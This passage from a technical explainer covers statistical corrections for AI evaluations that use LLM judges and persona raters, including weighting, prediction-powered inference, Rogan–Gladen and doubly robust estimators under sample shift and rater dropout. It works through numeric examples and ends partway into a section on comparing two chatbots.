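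Label shift means that the share of good outputs changes while good and bad outputs each look the same as before, so the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. For example, an update might make the health chatbot fail more often, but in the same ways as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which many more patients have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray.

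Concept drift means that the same kind of rater would rate the same kind of output differently than before. For example, if new medical guidance reverses the advice on a drug, doctors may reject a reply they previously approved.

### Two age groups and 1,000 ratings

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's outputs people would call unsafe. The target population is half younger and half older people. Younger people call 20% of outputs unsafe and older people call 40%, so the target value is 30%.

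The developer requests 1,000 ratings, 800 from younger people and 200 from older people. The younger raters complete all of theirs, but the older raters complete only half.

| Age group | Ratings requested | Ratings completed | "Unsafe" ratings | Weight | Weighted "unsafe" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 800 | 160 | 0.625 | 100 |
| Older | 200 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 200 | | 300 |

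The completed ratings average 200/900, or 0.22. The wrong age mix alone would have lowered the average from 0.30 to 0.24, and the dropout lowers it further. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.195 to 0.249, so it excludes the target value of 0.30.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the average by counting each completed rating more heavily if it comes from a group that the sample underrepresents:

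$$\hat\theta_{\text{IPW}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{completed}}\frac{\omega_i}{\pi_i}\,h_i$$

n is the number of ratings requested and hᵢ is a human rating. ωᵢ is the share of the target population in that rater's group divided by the group's share of the source sample, and πᵢ is the chance that someone in the group completes a rating. Younger people get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. For older people, ω is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and dividing by their completion rate of 0.5 gives a weight of 5. The weighted total is 300 "unsafe" ratings out of 1,000, which matches the target value of 0.30.

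In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) derive the same two-part weight for testing medical prediction models. A model may be used at a hospital with different patients, and doctors learn the true outcome only for the patients they chose to test.

A sample with the wrong age mix biases the results only if age affects the ratings, and the direction of the effect can vary. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that people over 60 rated Reddit comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), older raters were less likely to call chatbot conversations unsafe, and the size of the difference varied between ethnic groups. A developer therefore can't safely guess whether a young sample makes a system look better or worse.

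### Why the weights become unstable

Large weights make an estimate less precise because a few people have a lot of influence on it. A common measure of the loss, which Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, also use, is the effective sample size of the weights:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, this is 1,000²/2,812.5, so the 900 completed ratings give about as much precision as 356 equally weighted ones. The interval now extends about 5 points either side of 30%, compared with 2.7 points either side of the incorrect estimate.

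The loss of precision is much greater when a group is rare in the source sample. If older people made up only 2% of that sample, the developer would get ten ratings from them, each with a weight of 50. The 990 completed ratings would then give only about as much precision as 40 equally weighted ratings, and the estimate would move by five percentage points if one older person changed their answer.

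Outputs are harder to weight than age groups because almost every piece of text is unique, so the developer can't count how often each one appears in the two sets and needs a model to estimate ω. One method is to train a classifier to tell source items from target items. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an item a probability p of coming from the target set, then ω is p/(1 − p). This is 1 for an item that is equally likely to come from either set, 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99.

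Describing the items in more detail can make the problem worse. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains that adjusting for more characteristics makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but also makes it easier to predict which group each case belongs to. It then becomes less plausible that everything in the target population has some chance of appearing in the source sample, a condition called overlap. If the text is described in enough detail, a classifier might separate the two sets perfectly, and no useful weights would exist.

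Guerdan and colleagues found that weighting the source ratings to correct for bias can make the estimate much less accurate. They summarised each exchange between a user and a chatbot as 15 numbers, estimated the weights from these numbers and the raters' characteristics, and compared the weighted average with a plain average. On PRISM conversations, with GPT-5 standing in for the human raters, the plain average was off by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale and the weighted average by 25.5. On DICES, which has real human ratings on a four-point scale, weighting increased the error from 0.10 to 0.17. It reduced the error only on fully synthetic data, from 0.73 to 0.48. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so at most 7% of the time.

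Part of the huge error on PRISM may come from dividing by the number of ratings requested. If the estimated weights are too small on average, the estimate shrinks. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this problem, but not the instability.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also reports that weighting worked when the researchers created the shift themselves but failed when the shift was between naturally different kinds of task. It traces the failure to how the method represented the text.

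Weights can be bad even when the effective sample size is large. Landesberg and Narayan tried to estimate the quality of several chatbots by reweighting responses written by another chatbot, using GPT-5's ratings as the reference. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the responses to over 80%, but the estimates still put pairs of chatbots in the right order only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The chatbot that wrote the responses had rarely produced the kinds typical of the others, and smoothing could not add them. When each chatbot generated new responses and a corrected judge scored them, the estimates ordered pairs correctly 94% of the time.

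### Why prediction-powered inference inherits the bias

PPI corrects the judge's average with the error measured on the human-rated items, so its own bias is

$$\text{average error in the target population}-\text{average error in the completed ratings}$$

In the example with two age groups, this bias depends on how the simulated rater's errors differ between younger and older people. The table shows three hypothetical simulated raters.

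| Simulated rater | "Unsafe" for younger people | "Unsafe" for older people | Average error on completed ratings | Average over target population | PPI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no description of a person | 25% | 25% | +2.8 points | 25% | 22.2% |
| Persona rater, 10 points too high for both groups | 30% | 50% | +10 points | 40% | 30.0% |
| Persona rater that exaggerates the age gap | 20% | 60% | +2.2 points | 40% | 37.8% |

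The judge's ratings do not depend on who the human rater is, so PPI returns the biased human average of 22.2%. PPI++ gives the same estimate for any weight λ, because λ multiplies the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets, and both averages are 25%. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with younger people would not change this result.

With the first persona rater, PPI gives the right answer because the rater's error is the same for both groups. The second rater exaggerates the age gap, so PPI overshoots by almost eight points. Some models in Occhipinti and colleagues' tests also exaggerated differences between groups.

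Weighting the errors by 0.625 and 5 gives 30% in all three cases. The judge's errors are +5 points for younger people and −15 for older people, so their weighted average is −5 points, and subtracting that from 25% gives 30%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed this version of PPI for cases where the developer knows the weights. They tested it on census data about age and income, after changing the proportion of women and men in the unlabelled sample. The interval contained the true value, and the method needed 177 labelled people to detect the relationship between age and income, compared with 282 without predictions.

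In most rating projects, nobody knows the weights that would correct for a biased sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing PPI methods had no general strategy for covariate shift, and proposes versions that have one. Doubly robust estimators also fit a model to predict the human ratings, which gives some protection if the weights are wrong.

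Without such a correction, the intervals can miss the true value almost every time. Averaged over Guerdan and colleagues' test conditions, nominal 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value at most 3% of the time. Intervals from RePPI, the version that learns how simulated ratings relate to human ones, contained it 40% to 66% of the time. RePPI's coverage was poor even at dropout rates similar to those in real rating projects.

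### When the share of good outputs changes

Developers often collect human ratings once and reuse them for later batches of outputs, which may differ in quality. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid under label shift, while PPI does not.

The health chatbot's judge accepted 95% of the acceptable replies in the calibration set and 38.3% of the unacceptable ones. Suppose an update lowers the true share of acceptable replies from 70% to 50% and these two rates stay the same. The judge's overall acceptance rate will then be about 66.7%, 11.3 percentage points lower than before.

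| Method | Multiple of the 11.3-point drop | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Old human ratings alone | 0 | 70.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.68 | 62.3% |
| PPI | 1 | 58.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.76 | 50.0% |

PPI++ was the most precise method when both sets came from the same population, but here its estimate is further from the true value than PPI's because it stays closer to the old human average. It relies on how often people accept the replies that the judge accepts, which fell from 85% in the calibration set to 71% after the update. Rogan–Gladen relies on how often the judge accepts the replies that people accept, which has not changed.

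With the same 200 human ratings, the Rogan–Gladen interval would extend about 11 points on either side of its estimate. The PPI interval would be about half as wide, from 53% to 64%, and would not contain the true value.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations. They kept the true share of correct answers in the target set at 50% and varied the share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI and the other corrections they tested became biased whenever the two shares differed.

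Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted PPI to label shift in a similar way and used it to estimate how many of 329,832 underwater images from 2014 showed plankton. The human-labeled images came from 2013, when a different share showed plankton. The resulting interval contained the true number.

Lipton and colleagues also use label shift to detect changes without new human labels. If the judge does better than chance and its error rates are constant, its acceptance rate changes only when the true share of acceptable outputs changes. But the rate would also change if the chatbot started writing longer replies and the judge rated them more favorably than people did, so a change in the rate does not prove label shift.

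### Why a change of raters is different

A judge's sensitivity and specificity are measured against a particular group of people, so they can change when the people do, even if the judge and the outputs stay the same. Suppose that, of 100 outputs, 20 seem unsafe to everyone, another 20 seem unsafe only to older people, and 60 seem safe to everyone. The judge flags 18 of the first 20, 4 of the second 20, and 3 of the remaining 60. It catches 18 of the 20 outputs that younger people call unsafe, a sensitivity of 90%, but only 22 of the 40 that older people call unsafe, or 55%.

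Rogan–Gladen therefore fails just as PPI does in the example with two age groups. The judge flags 25% of outputs regardless of who the raters are, and the formula returns 22%, the average of the completed ratings. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as a single correct answer for each output, and their result does not cover raters who systematically disagree.

The error rates can also change when the outputs change, even if the raters stay the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the change in average sensitivity equals a covariance between the weights and the judge's accuracy on different kinds of good output. Specificity works the same way for bad outputs. The formula becomes biased if the judge is unusually accurate or inaccurate on the kinds of output that become more common.

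For example, suppose a judge rejects 80% of bad short replies but only 40% of bad long ones. If half of the bad replies in the calibration set are long, the judge's specificity is 60%. If 80% of a new chatbot version's bad replies are long, specificity falls to 48%. If the judge's sensitivity is 95% and 70% of the new version's replies are actually acceptable, a correction that still uses 60% specificity would give an estimate of about 77% acceptable. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long replies, correcting each group's result and combining them. This requires enough human ratings in each group.

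*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an evaluation in which neither correction was reliable. It had 300 target items and a separate audit of 288, but no evidence that the judge's error rates in the audit applied to the target. The interval for the corrected difference between two versions included zero. Auditing more items would have narrowed the interval, but it would not have made it any safer to assume that the error rates carried over.

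### Choosing an assumption

The right correction depends on what the developer has reason to believe stayed the same.

| Situation | What has to stay the same | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| People rate a random sample of the target outputs, the raters are typical, and nobody drops out | Everything except chance variation | PPI++ |
| The sample has the wrong mix of ages or topics | Ratings by the same kind of person of the same kind of output | Weights for the mix |
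| Some kinds of rater skip more items | Within each recorded group, people who skip would rate like those who don't | Weights for completion |
| An update changes how often the chatbot fails, but not how | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | Rogan–Gladen |
| People's standards or the rating instructions change | Nothing the old ratings can supply | New human ratings |

Lipton and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that covariate shift fits when the features cause the label, and label shift fits when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. A rating is caused by who reads the reply and what it says, so covariate shift usually better describes a change in raters or topics. Label shift is more plausible when a fault in the system comes first, such as a broken search tool that makes the same kind of outdated answer more common.

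### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting fails when a group is absent from the source sample. If the developer had no ratings from older people, their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. The developer could conclude only that the target value is between 10%, if older people would call nothing unsafe, and 60%, if they would call everything unsafe. The developer could drop older people from the target population, but the estimate would then describe only younger people. A persona rater could fill the gap with a guess, but the developer would have no human ratings to check it against.

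Unrecorded causes of dropout are harder to notice. In the example, half of the older people's ratings were missing, and the weight of 5 was correct because the missing ratings were like the completed ones. Suppose instead that older people often stop when they find an output unsafe, because it upsets them. They complete a quarter of those ratings, but two thirds of the ratings for outputs they find safe. The overall completion rate is still one half, so the weights are the same, but only 20% of the older people's completed ratings are "unsafe". The weighted estimate is therefore 20% instead of 30%, and nothing in the completed ratings reveals the error.

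Ulichney and Coston point out that a developer cannot use the observed data to test directly whether dropout depends only on recorded characteristics, or whether similar people would give the same ratings in both populations. Recording more about the raters can make the assumption about dropout more plausible. For example, Guerdan and colleagues note that weak English can affect both whether people pass attention checks and how they rate. If the developer records language ability, the weights can account for it.

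Weighting can't correct for concept drift, because the old ratings no longer show what people think. It can also fail when raters differ from users in a way that wasn't recorded. If the older people on a crowdwork site are more comfortable with technology than the chatbot's older users, the two groups may rate the same reply differently, and weighting by age won't remove the difference.

The only direct check is to collect some human ratings from the target population. Landesberg and Narayan recommend learning a correction on one system, then using a small sample from each new system to test whether the corrected scores are right on average. In their experiment, the correction passed for three new chatbots and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose corrected scores were far too high. After a failed test, they advise against reporting a quality estimate until the developer fits a new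 correction.

A small test can easily miss a moderate problem. For the health chatbot's judge, the average error on 50 replies has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the test would usually miss a five-point change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* adds that a test using human labels from the new setting should be compared with the simpler option of fitting a new correction directly on those labels.

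## How does a doubly robust estimator combine persona and human ratings?

To use a doubly robust estimator, the developer first trains a model on the human ratings to predict how the target population would rate the AI's outputs. Persona ratings can make these predictions more accurate, but the method does not depend on them being good. The developer then uses the same human ratings to measure the prediction errors, giving more weight to the kinds of rater and output that the source sample underrepresents. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. In tests by Guerdan and colleagues, the estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value 86% to 100% of the time on average, far more often than RePPI's intervals did.

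### Predictions plus weighted errors

The method needs two samples. The source sample contains the completed human ratings, each with the rater's characteristics and the output they rated. The target sample pairs outputs from the system in use with the characteristics of the people who use it, and has no human ratings. A persona rater rates every pair in both samples.

The prediction model learns from the source sample to predict a human rating from the rater's characteristics (x), the content of the output (v) and the persona rating (s). If μ̂ is its prediction, the estimate is

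$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{target}}\hat\mu(x_i,v_i,s_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{completed}}\frac{\omega_j}{\pi_j}\bigl(h_j-\hat\mu(x_j,v_j,s_j)\bigr)$$

The first part averages the predictions over the N pairs in the target sample. The second part averages the prediction errors on the completed human ratings, h. As in inverse-probability weighting, ω corrects for the wrong mix of raters or outputs, π is the chance that someone completes a rating, and n is the number of ratings requested.

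In the case with two age groups, the true share of "unsafe" ratings in the target population is 30%. Suppose the prediction model underestimates the age gap and predicts 25% for younger people and 30% for older people. Half of the target population is older, so the predictions average 27.5%.

| Age group | Prediction | Human ratings | Error | Completed ratings | Weight | Weighted sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
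| Younger | 25% | 20% | −5 points | 800 | 0.625 | −25 |
| Older | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 100 | 5 | +50 |
| Total | | | | 900 | | +25 |

Dividing 25 by the 1,000 ratings requested gives a correction of 2.5 points, and 27.5% plus 2.5 points is 30%.

Several simpler methods are special cases of this formula. If the model predicts zero for everything, only the weighted human ratings remain, and the formula becomes inverse-probability weighting. It becomes ordinary PPI if everyone completes their ratings, every weight is 1, and the prediction is the simulated rating.

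Doubly robust estimation comes from statistical research on missing data, and Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces it to work by Robins and Rotnitzky in 1994. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) explains that the average of the observed answers reliably estimates the average among people who answered, but in general the observed data alone cannot give a similarly reliable estimate for the whole population. Every method therefore needs an assumption about the people who did not answer. A doubly robust estimator can use either of two assumptions, one about how those people would have answered and the other about why their answers are missing.

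### When one part is wrong, and when both are

The next table changes the predictions and the weights in the same example.

| Predictions (younger, older) | Weights (younger, older) | Average prediction | Correction in points | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 30% | 0.625, 5 (correct) | 27.5% | +2.5 | 30.0% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.625, 5 (correct) | 50.0% | −20.0 | 30.0% |
| 20%, 40% (correct) | Any | 30.0% | 0 | 30.0% |
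| 25%, 30% | Equal | 27.5% | −3.3 | 24.2% |
| 25%, 30% | 0.625, 2.5 | 27.5% | 0 | 27.5% |
| 25%, 30% | 0.625, 10 | 27.5% | +7.5 | 35.0% |

If the weights are correct, the estimate is right even when the predictions are very inaccurate, because the weighted errors measure how far off the predictions are in the target population. The estimate is also right if the predictions are correct, because their errors then average zero within each age group and the correction is zero whatever the weights.

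An unweighted correction fails because 800 of the 900 completed ratings come from younger people. The predicted ratings for this group are too high, so the correction lowers an estimate that was already too low.

The last two rows show what can happen when both parts are wrong. A developer who corrects for the age mix but forgets that half of the older people's ratings are missing would use a weight of 2.5, and the correction would have no effect. A developer who thinks that older people complete only a quarter of their ratings would use a weight of 10. The resulting estimate would be five points too high, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected predictions.

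### Why the two errors multiply

Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, developed the general method on which the estimator builds. They show that, for fixed predictions and weights, the bias is the average product of the two errors:

$$\text{bias}=E_s\bigl[(\alpha_0-\hat\alpha)(\hat\mu-\mu_0)\bigr]$$

Here α̂ is the weight the developer uses and α₀ is the correct weight. Both are set to zero for ratings that nobody completed. μ̂ is the prediction and μ₀ is the true average rating for that kind of person and output. E is the average over all ratings requested in the source sample.

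In the row with a weight of 2.5, older people's completed ratings make up a tenth of the requests, their weight is 2.5 too low, and the prediction for them is 0.10 too low. The bias is 0.1 × 2.5 × (−0.10), or −2.5 percentage points. Halving either error would halve the bias. Halving both, with a prediction of 35% and a weight of 3.75 for older people, would cut the bias to a quarter and give an estimate of 29.4%.

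For the estimate to be biased, both errors also have to affect the same kinds of rating. If the weights were wrong only for older people and the predictions only for younger people, the product of the two errors would be zero for every rating and the estimate would be unbiased.

A valid confidence interval needs more than a small bias. The interval gets narrower as the samples grow, so a bias that shrinks more slowly would eventually push the true value outside it. Guerdan and colleagues therefore require that

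$$\|\hat\alpha-\alpha_0\|\times\|\hat\mu-\mu_0\|\ \text{ shrinks faster than }\ \frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

where the double bars stand for the typical size of each error (its root mean square). This is the product-of-errors condition. It helps because flexible models often learn slowly. If a model's error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$, the developer needs sixteen times as much data to halve it. Neither model could support a valid interval alone at that speed, but two models that each learn slightly faster can do so together.

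The condition also makes the claim of double robustness more precise. Guerdan and colleagues describe their intervals as valid if either model is "of sufficient quality", by which they mean that the product of the two models' errors is small enough. Their proof also assumes that both models approach the truth as the amount of data grows. If one model stays wrong however much data there is, the estimate will still be right on average if the other model is perfect, but the proof no longer guarantees the interval's coverage.

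### Cross-fitting

Like RePPI, this method uses cross-fitting, which measures a model's errors only on ratings it was not trained on. Without cross-fitting, a model that had memorised its training ratings would show no errors on them, and the estimate in the example would stay at 27.5%.

Guerdan and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Split the source sample at random into five equal parts.
2. Set one part aside. Train the prediction model on the other four, and use the same four parts and the target sample to learn the weights.
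3. Average the model's predictions over the target sample, then correct them with the weighted errors on the part that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other parts and average the five estimates.

The procedure uses every human rating both to train the models and to correct them, but never for both in the same round. It doesn't add ratings from rare groups, though. With 100 completed ratings from older people, each round would train on about 80 and measure errors on about 20.

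### Learning the weights with a Riesz loss

When the two samples differ only in age, the developer can count people and divide. For text, the usual approach is to train one model to estimate ω and another to estimate π, then divide the first estimate by the second. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a classifier can be good at telling source items from target items and still give inaccurate probabilities, and that dividing one estimate by another compounds their errors. If ω is 2.5 and π is 0.5, the correct weight is 5, but estimates of 3.5 and 0.35 give a weight of 10.

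A Riesz loss avoids the division by learning the ratio, β = ω/π, directly. (The name comes from a theorem that shows when suitable weights exist.) A loss is a number that a model tries to make as small as possible during training. The Riesz loss is

$$L(\beta)=E_s\bigl[c\,\beta^2\bigr]-2E_t\bigl[\beta\bigr]$$

where c is 1 for a completed rating and 0 for a missing one. The first average is over the source sample and the second is over the target sample.

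In the case with two age groups, completed ratings from younger people make up 0.8 of the requests, and younger people make up 0.5 of the target population. If their weight is b, their part of the loss is 0.8b² − 2 × 0.5b, or 0.8b² − b, which is smallest at b = 0.625. For older people, it is 0.1b² − b, which is smallest at b = 5. These are the correct weights, and we can find them without estimating ω or π separately.

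It works in general because the correct weights, β₀, make the source sample match the target population, so E_t[β] equals E_s[cβ₀β]. Substituting this into the loss and completing the square gives

$$L(\beta)=E_s\bigl[c\,(\beta-\beta_0)^2\bigr]-E_s\bigl[c\,\beta_0^2\bigr]$$

The last term doesn't depend on β, so minimising the loss also minimises the squared error in the weights. The developer can do this without seeing the correct weights.

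*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) likewise finds that learning the weights directly can reduce instability when some people have a very small chance of appearing in the sample. But the method can't learn a weight for a group with no ratings. If no older person completed a rating, their part of the loss would be −b, which keeps falling as b grows, so there would be no best weight.

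### What the persona ratings add

In the theory behind the estimator, Guerdan and colleagues assume that a persona rating depends only on the stated characteristics, the output and chance. The persona rating therefore adds no information about a person's rating beyond what those characteristics and that output already provide. With enough human ratings, a good prediction model could learn to predict people's ratings equally well without persona ratings.

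The formula for the variance of the estimate in large samples reflects this:

$$\frac{\text{Var}_t(\mu_0)}{N}+\frac{1}{n}\,E_s\bigl[\alpha_0^2\,\text{Var}(h\mid x,v)\bigr]$$

The first term is the variation in average ratings across the target sample. The second is the squared weights multiplied by the variation in human ratings that the rater's characteristics and the content don't explain. Neither term includes the persona rating.

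For the two age groups, suppose the target sample has 10,000 pairs and the model uses only the rater's age. The 95% interval is then 30% plus or minus five points, about the same as with weighting alone, because age explains little of the variation in ratings. The 100 ratings from older people account for 92% of the estimate's variance. If the model could also use the text to explain half of the variation within each age group, the interval would shrink to about plus or minus 3.6 points.

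Persona ratings can help the prediction model reach that level of accuracy with few human ratings. A small model trained on 900 ratings is unlikely to learn which combinations of medicines are dangerous, but a language model may have already learned this and can summarize it in a single number. The prediction model then only has to learn how that number relates to people's ratings. If the persona ratings are useless, the prediction model can learn to give them no weight, but it may then need many more human ratings before its errors are small enough for the interval to be valid.

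### When the developer controls who gets rated

The weights are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how the source sample was selected. Kim considers a developer who runs a judge on every item and then picks some at random for human rating. The developer sets each item's chance of selection, so the weights are known and the estimate is valid even if the prediction model is wrong.

That lets the developer plan the number of ratings in advance and send people more of the items on which the judge is less reliable, as in Zrnic and Candès's method. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 items of each of two kinds, and explains 80% of the variation on one kind but only 30% on the other. To match 200 human ratings, the developer needs 33 human ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. If every item has the same chance of being sent to people, the formula gives about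 101.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related design whose intervals remain valid even if the developer checks the results repeatedly and stops early. The researchers made the judges too generous, raised the correlation between their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and made them all fail on the same 8% of items. The intervals stayed valid in all three cases because their validity came from randomly choosing which items humans rated.

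Neither design helps if the people who agree to rate differ from the system's users, or if many of them skip assigned items. The developer then has to estimate the weights. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* offers a simpler alternative for covariate shift. Its estimators are easy to compute for many kinds of question but generally do not reach the lowest possible variance.

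### The Persona Simulation Framework

To test coverage, researchers need to know the true answer, how the sample is biased and how good the persona ratings are. Real rating projects rarely provide all three, so Guerdan and colleagues built the Persona Simulation Framework, which creates biased samples from three sets of data.

| | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,500 source and 2,500 target cases | 1,000 real conversations | 300 real conversations |
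| "Human" ratings | From a formula with random noise | From GPT-5, 50 per item | From people, 25 per item |
| Question | None | Helpfulness, from 1 to 100 | Harmfulness, from 1 to 4 |
| Source outputs | No text | Users had to raise a controversial topic | One type of harm |
| Target outputs | No text | Users chose what to discuss | Several types of harm |

The source raters for PRISM and DICES had the same mix of characteristics as the DICES raters, while the target raters matched the US population. For example, 65% of the source raters had a college degree and 46% belonged to Generation Z, compared with 38% and 25% of the target raters.

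The researchers then varied three things, including the covariate shift, which they changed by putting more or fewer target conversations in the source sample and by making its mix of raters more or less like the target mix. On DICES, the choice of conversations affected the measured shift much more than the choice of raters did, so the results are more informative about unrepresentative conversations than about unrepresentative raters.

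The researchers varied dropout by deleting ratings. For PRISM, GPT-5 gave a rating and indicated whether it would rather abstain, and the researchers turned this into a probability that the rating would be missing. For DICES, they used raters' reports of how well they had understood the task. The simulated dropout rates were similar to those in the original projects, where 7% and 15% of raters were missing.

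Finally, they controlled the quality of the persona ratings by adding errors to the "human" ones:

$$s=\rho h+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z+\eta R$$

ρ sets the correlation with the human ratings, z is random noise with the same spread as those ratings, and R is the length of the scale. η adds a constant bias. Results that fell outside the scale moved to its nearest end. When the researchers varied shift or dropout, they set ρ to 0.6 and η to 0.1, which adds about ten points on PRISM's 100-point scale.

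### Coverage in the tests

The researchers ran 40 trials in each setting. The table gives the averages for five methods over all settings. Every interval was supposed to have 95% coverage.

| Method | Coverage, synthetic | Coverage, PRISM | Coverage, DICES | Average error, PRISM | Average error, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Doubly robust, ω and π learned separately | 85% | 82% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.05 |
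| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Predictions without a correction | 44% | 2% | 4% | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 0.34 |

The Riesz version had the best coverage and the smallest average error on all three datasets. How the developer learned the weights made a large difference. On DICES, the version that learned ω and π separately had lower coverage than RePPI, which does not correct for a biased sample.

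Some of the extra coverage came from wider intervals. On DICES, the Riesz version's intervals averaged 0.09 points wide, compared with 0.05 for RePPI. On the synthetic data, they extended nearly five times the average error on either side of the estimate, roughly twice the distance needed for 95% coverage if the errors are bell-shaped and centred on zero. On PRISM, however, the Riesz version's intervals were slightly narrower than those of the other doubly robust version and still contained the true value more often.

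The zero for persona ratings alone is weak evidence about real persona raters, because the researchers had usually made the ratings about ten points too high on PRISM and the intervals were only 1.3 points wide. The result does show that the doubly robust estimator can remove a known bias of that size.

Higher dropout sometimes improved the older methods' coverage on the synthetic data. The people who remained happened to resemble the target population more closely, so the two kinds of sampling bias partly cancelled out. A developer who corrected only one bias could have made the estimate worse.

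### Real persona raters

On DICES, Guerdan and colleagues also used persona ratings from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The correlation between persona and human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. The doubly robust estimator had much better coverage than RePPI with all four models, and coverage was better with models whose ratings had higher correlations.

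With artificial persona ratings, the estimator reached valid coverage on PRISM and DICES when the correlation was at least 0.65. None of the real models came close to that correlation, but several gave coverage about as good as that of artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of persona rating contain different information. The researchers made each artificial rating from one person's actual rating, so it partly reflects that person's quirks. A real persona rater is given only the person's stated characteristics and the output. Its ratings can help predict the average rating for that kind of person, which is what the estimator needs, but not how an individual differs from that average. If such individual differences made up 60% of the variation in ratings, even a perfect prediction of every average would have a correlation of only 0.63 with individual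 ratings.

The artificial ratings also break the assumption that persona ratings depend only on the stated characteristics, the output and chance. Tests with real models therefore give better evidence of what persona ratings contribute, but the researchers ran them only on DICES.

### How far the results apply

The PRISM results show that the method can handle real conversations, but not that it can predict real people's opinions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 responses scored by human participants, but the researchers replaced those scores with GPT-5's, which gave them many ratings of the same response from simulated raters with different descriptions. If GPT-5's ratings vary less than people's, as those of instruction-tuned models often do, they are also easier to predict.

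The Riesz version's coverage was lowest on DICES, the only one of the three tests that used human ratings of real outputs. Those ratings came from a diverse group of raters recruited by Aroyo and colleagues. Averaged over all the settings, the Riesz version's 95% intervals missed the true value 14% of the time, nearly three times as often as they should have. That average is too precise for luck to explain the gap, though coverage in a single setting, with 40 trials, could differ from 95% by several points through luck.

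A developer may also find it hard to reproduce the reported coverage. Guerdan and colleagues tried neural networks of two sizes and chose the smaller one partly because it improved coverage across different amounts of shift. They could measure coverage because they knew the true answer. A developer running a real evaluation doesn't know it and would have to choose a network in another way, such as by how well it predicts unseen human ratings.

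The weighted correction can add noise when the source sample contains few outputs like those in the target population. Landesberg and Narayan expected a doubly robust version of their corrected judge, which also used another chatbot's recorded responses, to do better. It put 94.1% of pairs of chatbots in the right order, compared with 94.4% for the corrected judge alone, so the extra complexity brought no benefit. In Guerdan and colleagues' tests, however, the doubly robust estimator did much better than predictions without a weighted correction, though the intervals for those predictions also ignored the uncertainty in the prediction model.

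The proof also assumes that the samples are independent, but ratings of the same conversation tend to be similar, as do ratings by the same person. Suppose 25 people each rate the same 300 conversations, and any two ratings of the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2. For a plain average, the 7,500 ratings would give only as much information as about 1,300 independent ones, and an interval that ignored this would be less than half as wide as it should be. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) extends doubly robust estimation to grouped ratings. For cross-fitting, the developer should keep all the ratings of one conversation in the same part. Otherwise the model could memorise a conversation from some of its ratings and then predict the rest too well, which would make it seem more accurate than it is.

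Finally, the method assumes no concept drift, and the tests could not show what happens when there is some. In the PRISM test, for example, GPT-5 rated both the source and the target conversations. If the older people in the target population had become stricter and now called 50% of outputs unsafe instead of 40%, the true figure would be 35%. The estimator would still give 30%, even with correct weights and a model that perfectly predicted the old ratings.

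## Can corrected ratings show which of two systems is better?

Corrected ratings can show which of two systems is better, but usually only if people have rated some outputs from both. A judge may make different errors on each system, so a correction based on human ratings of only one system can make one of two equally good systems look clearly better.

### How a correction can widen a false gap

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, both give acceptable replies 70% of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.7 on both, so it wrongly accepts 30% of the bad replies from either one. Its sensitivity is 0.9 on A but only 0.8 on B, perhaps because B writes in a plainer style. The judge's acceptance rates are then

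$$0.9\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=72\%\ \text{for A},\qquad 0.8\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=65\%\ \text{for B}$$

The developer has human ratings only for A, so it puts the simulated rater's error rates on A into the Rogan–Gladen formula for both chatbots. The table compares the result with other choices.

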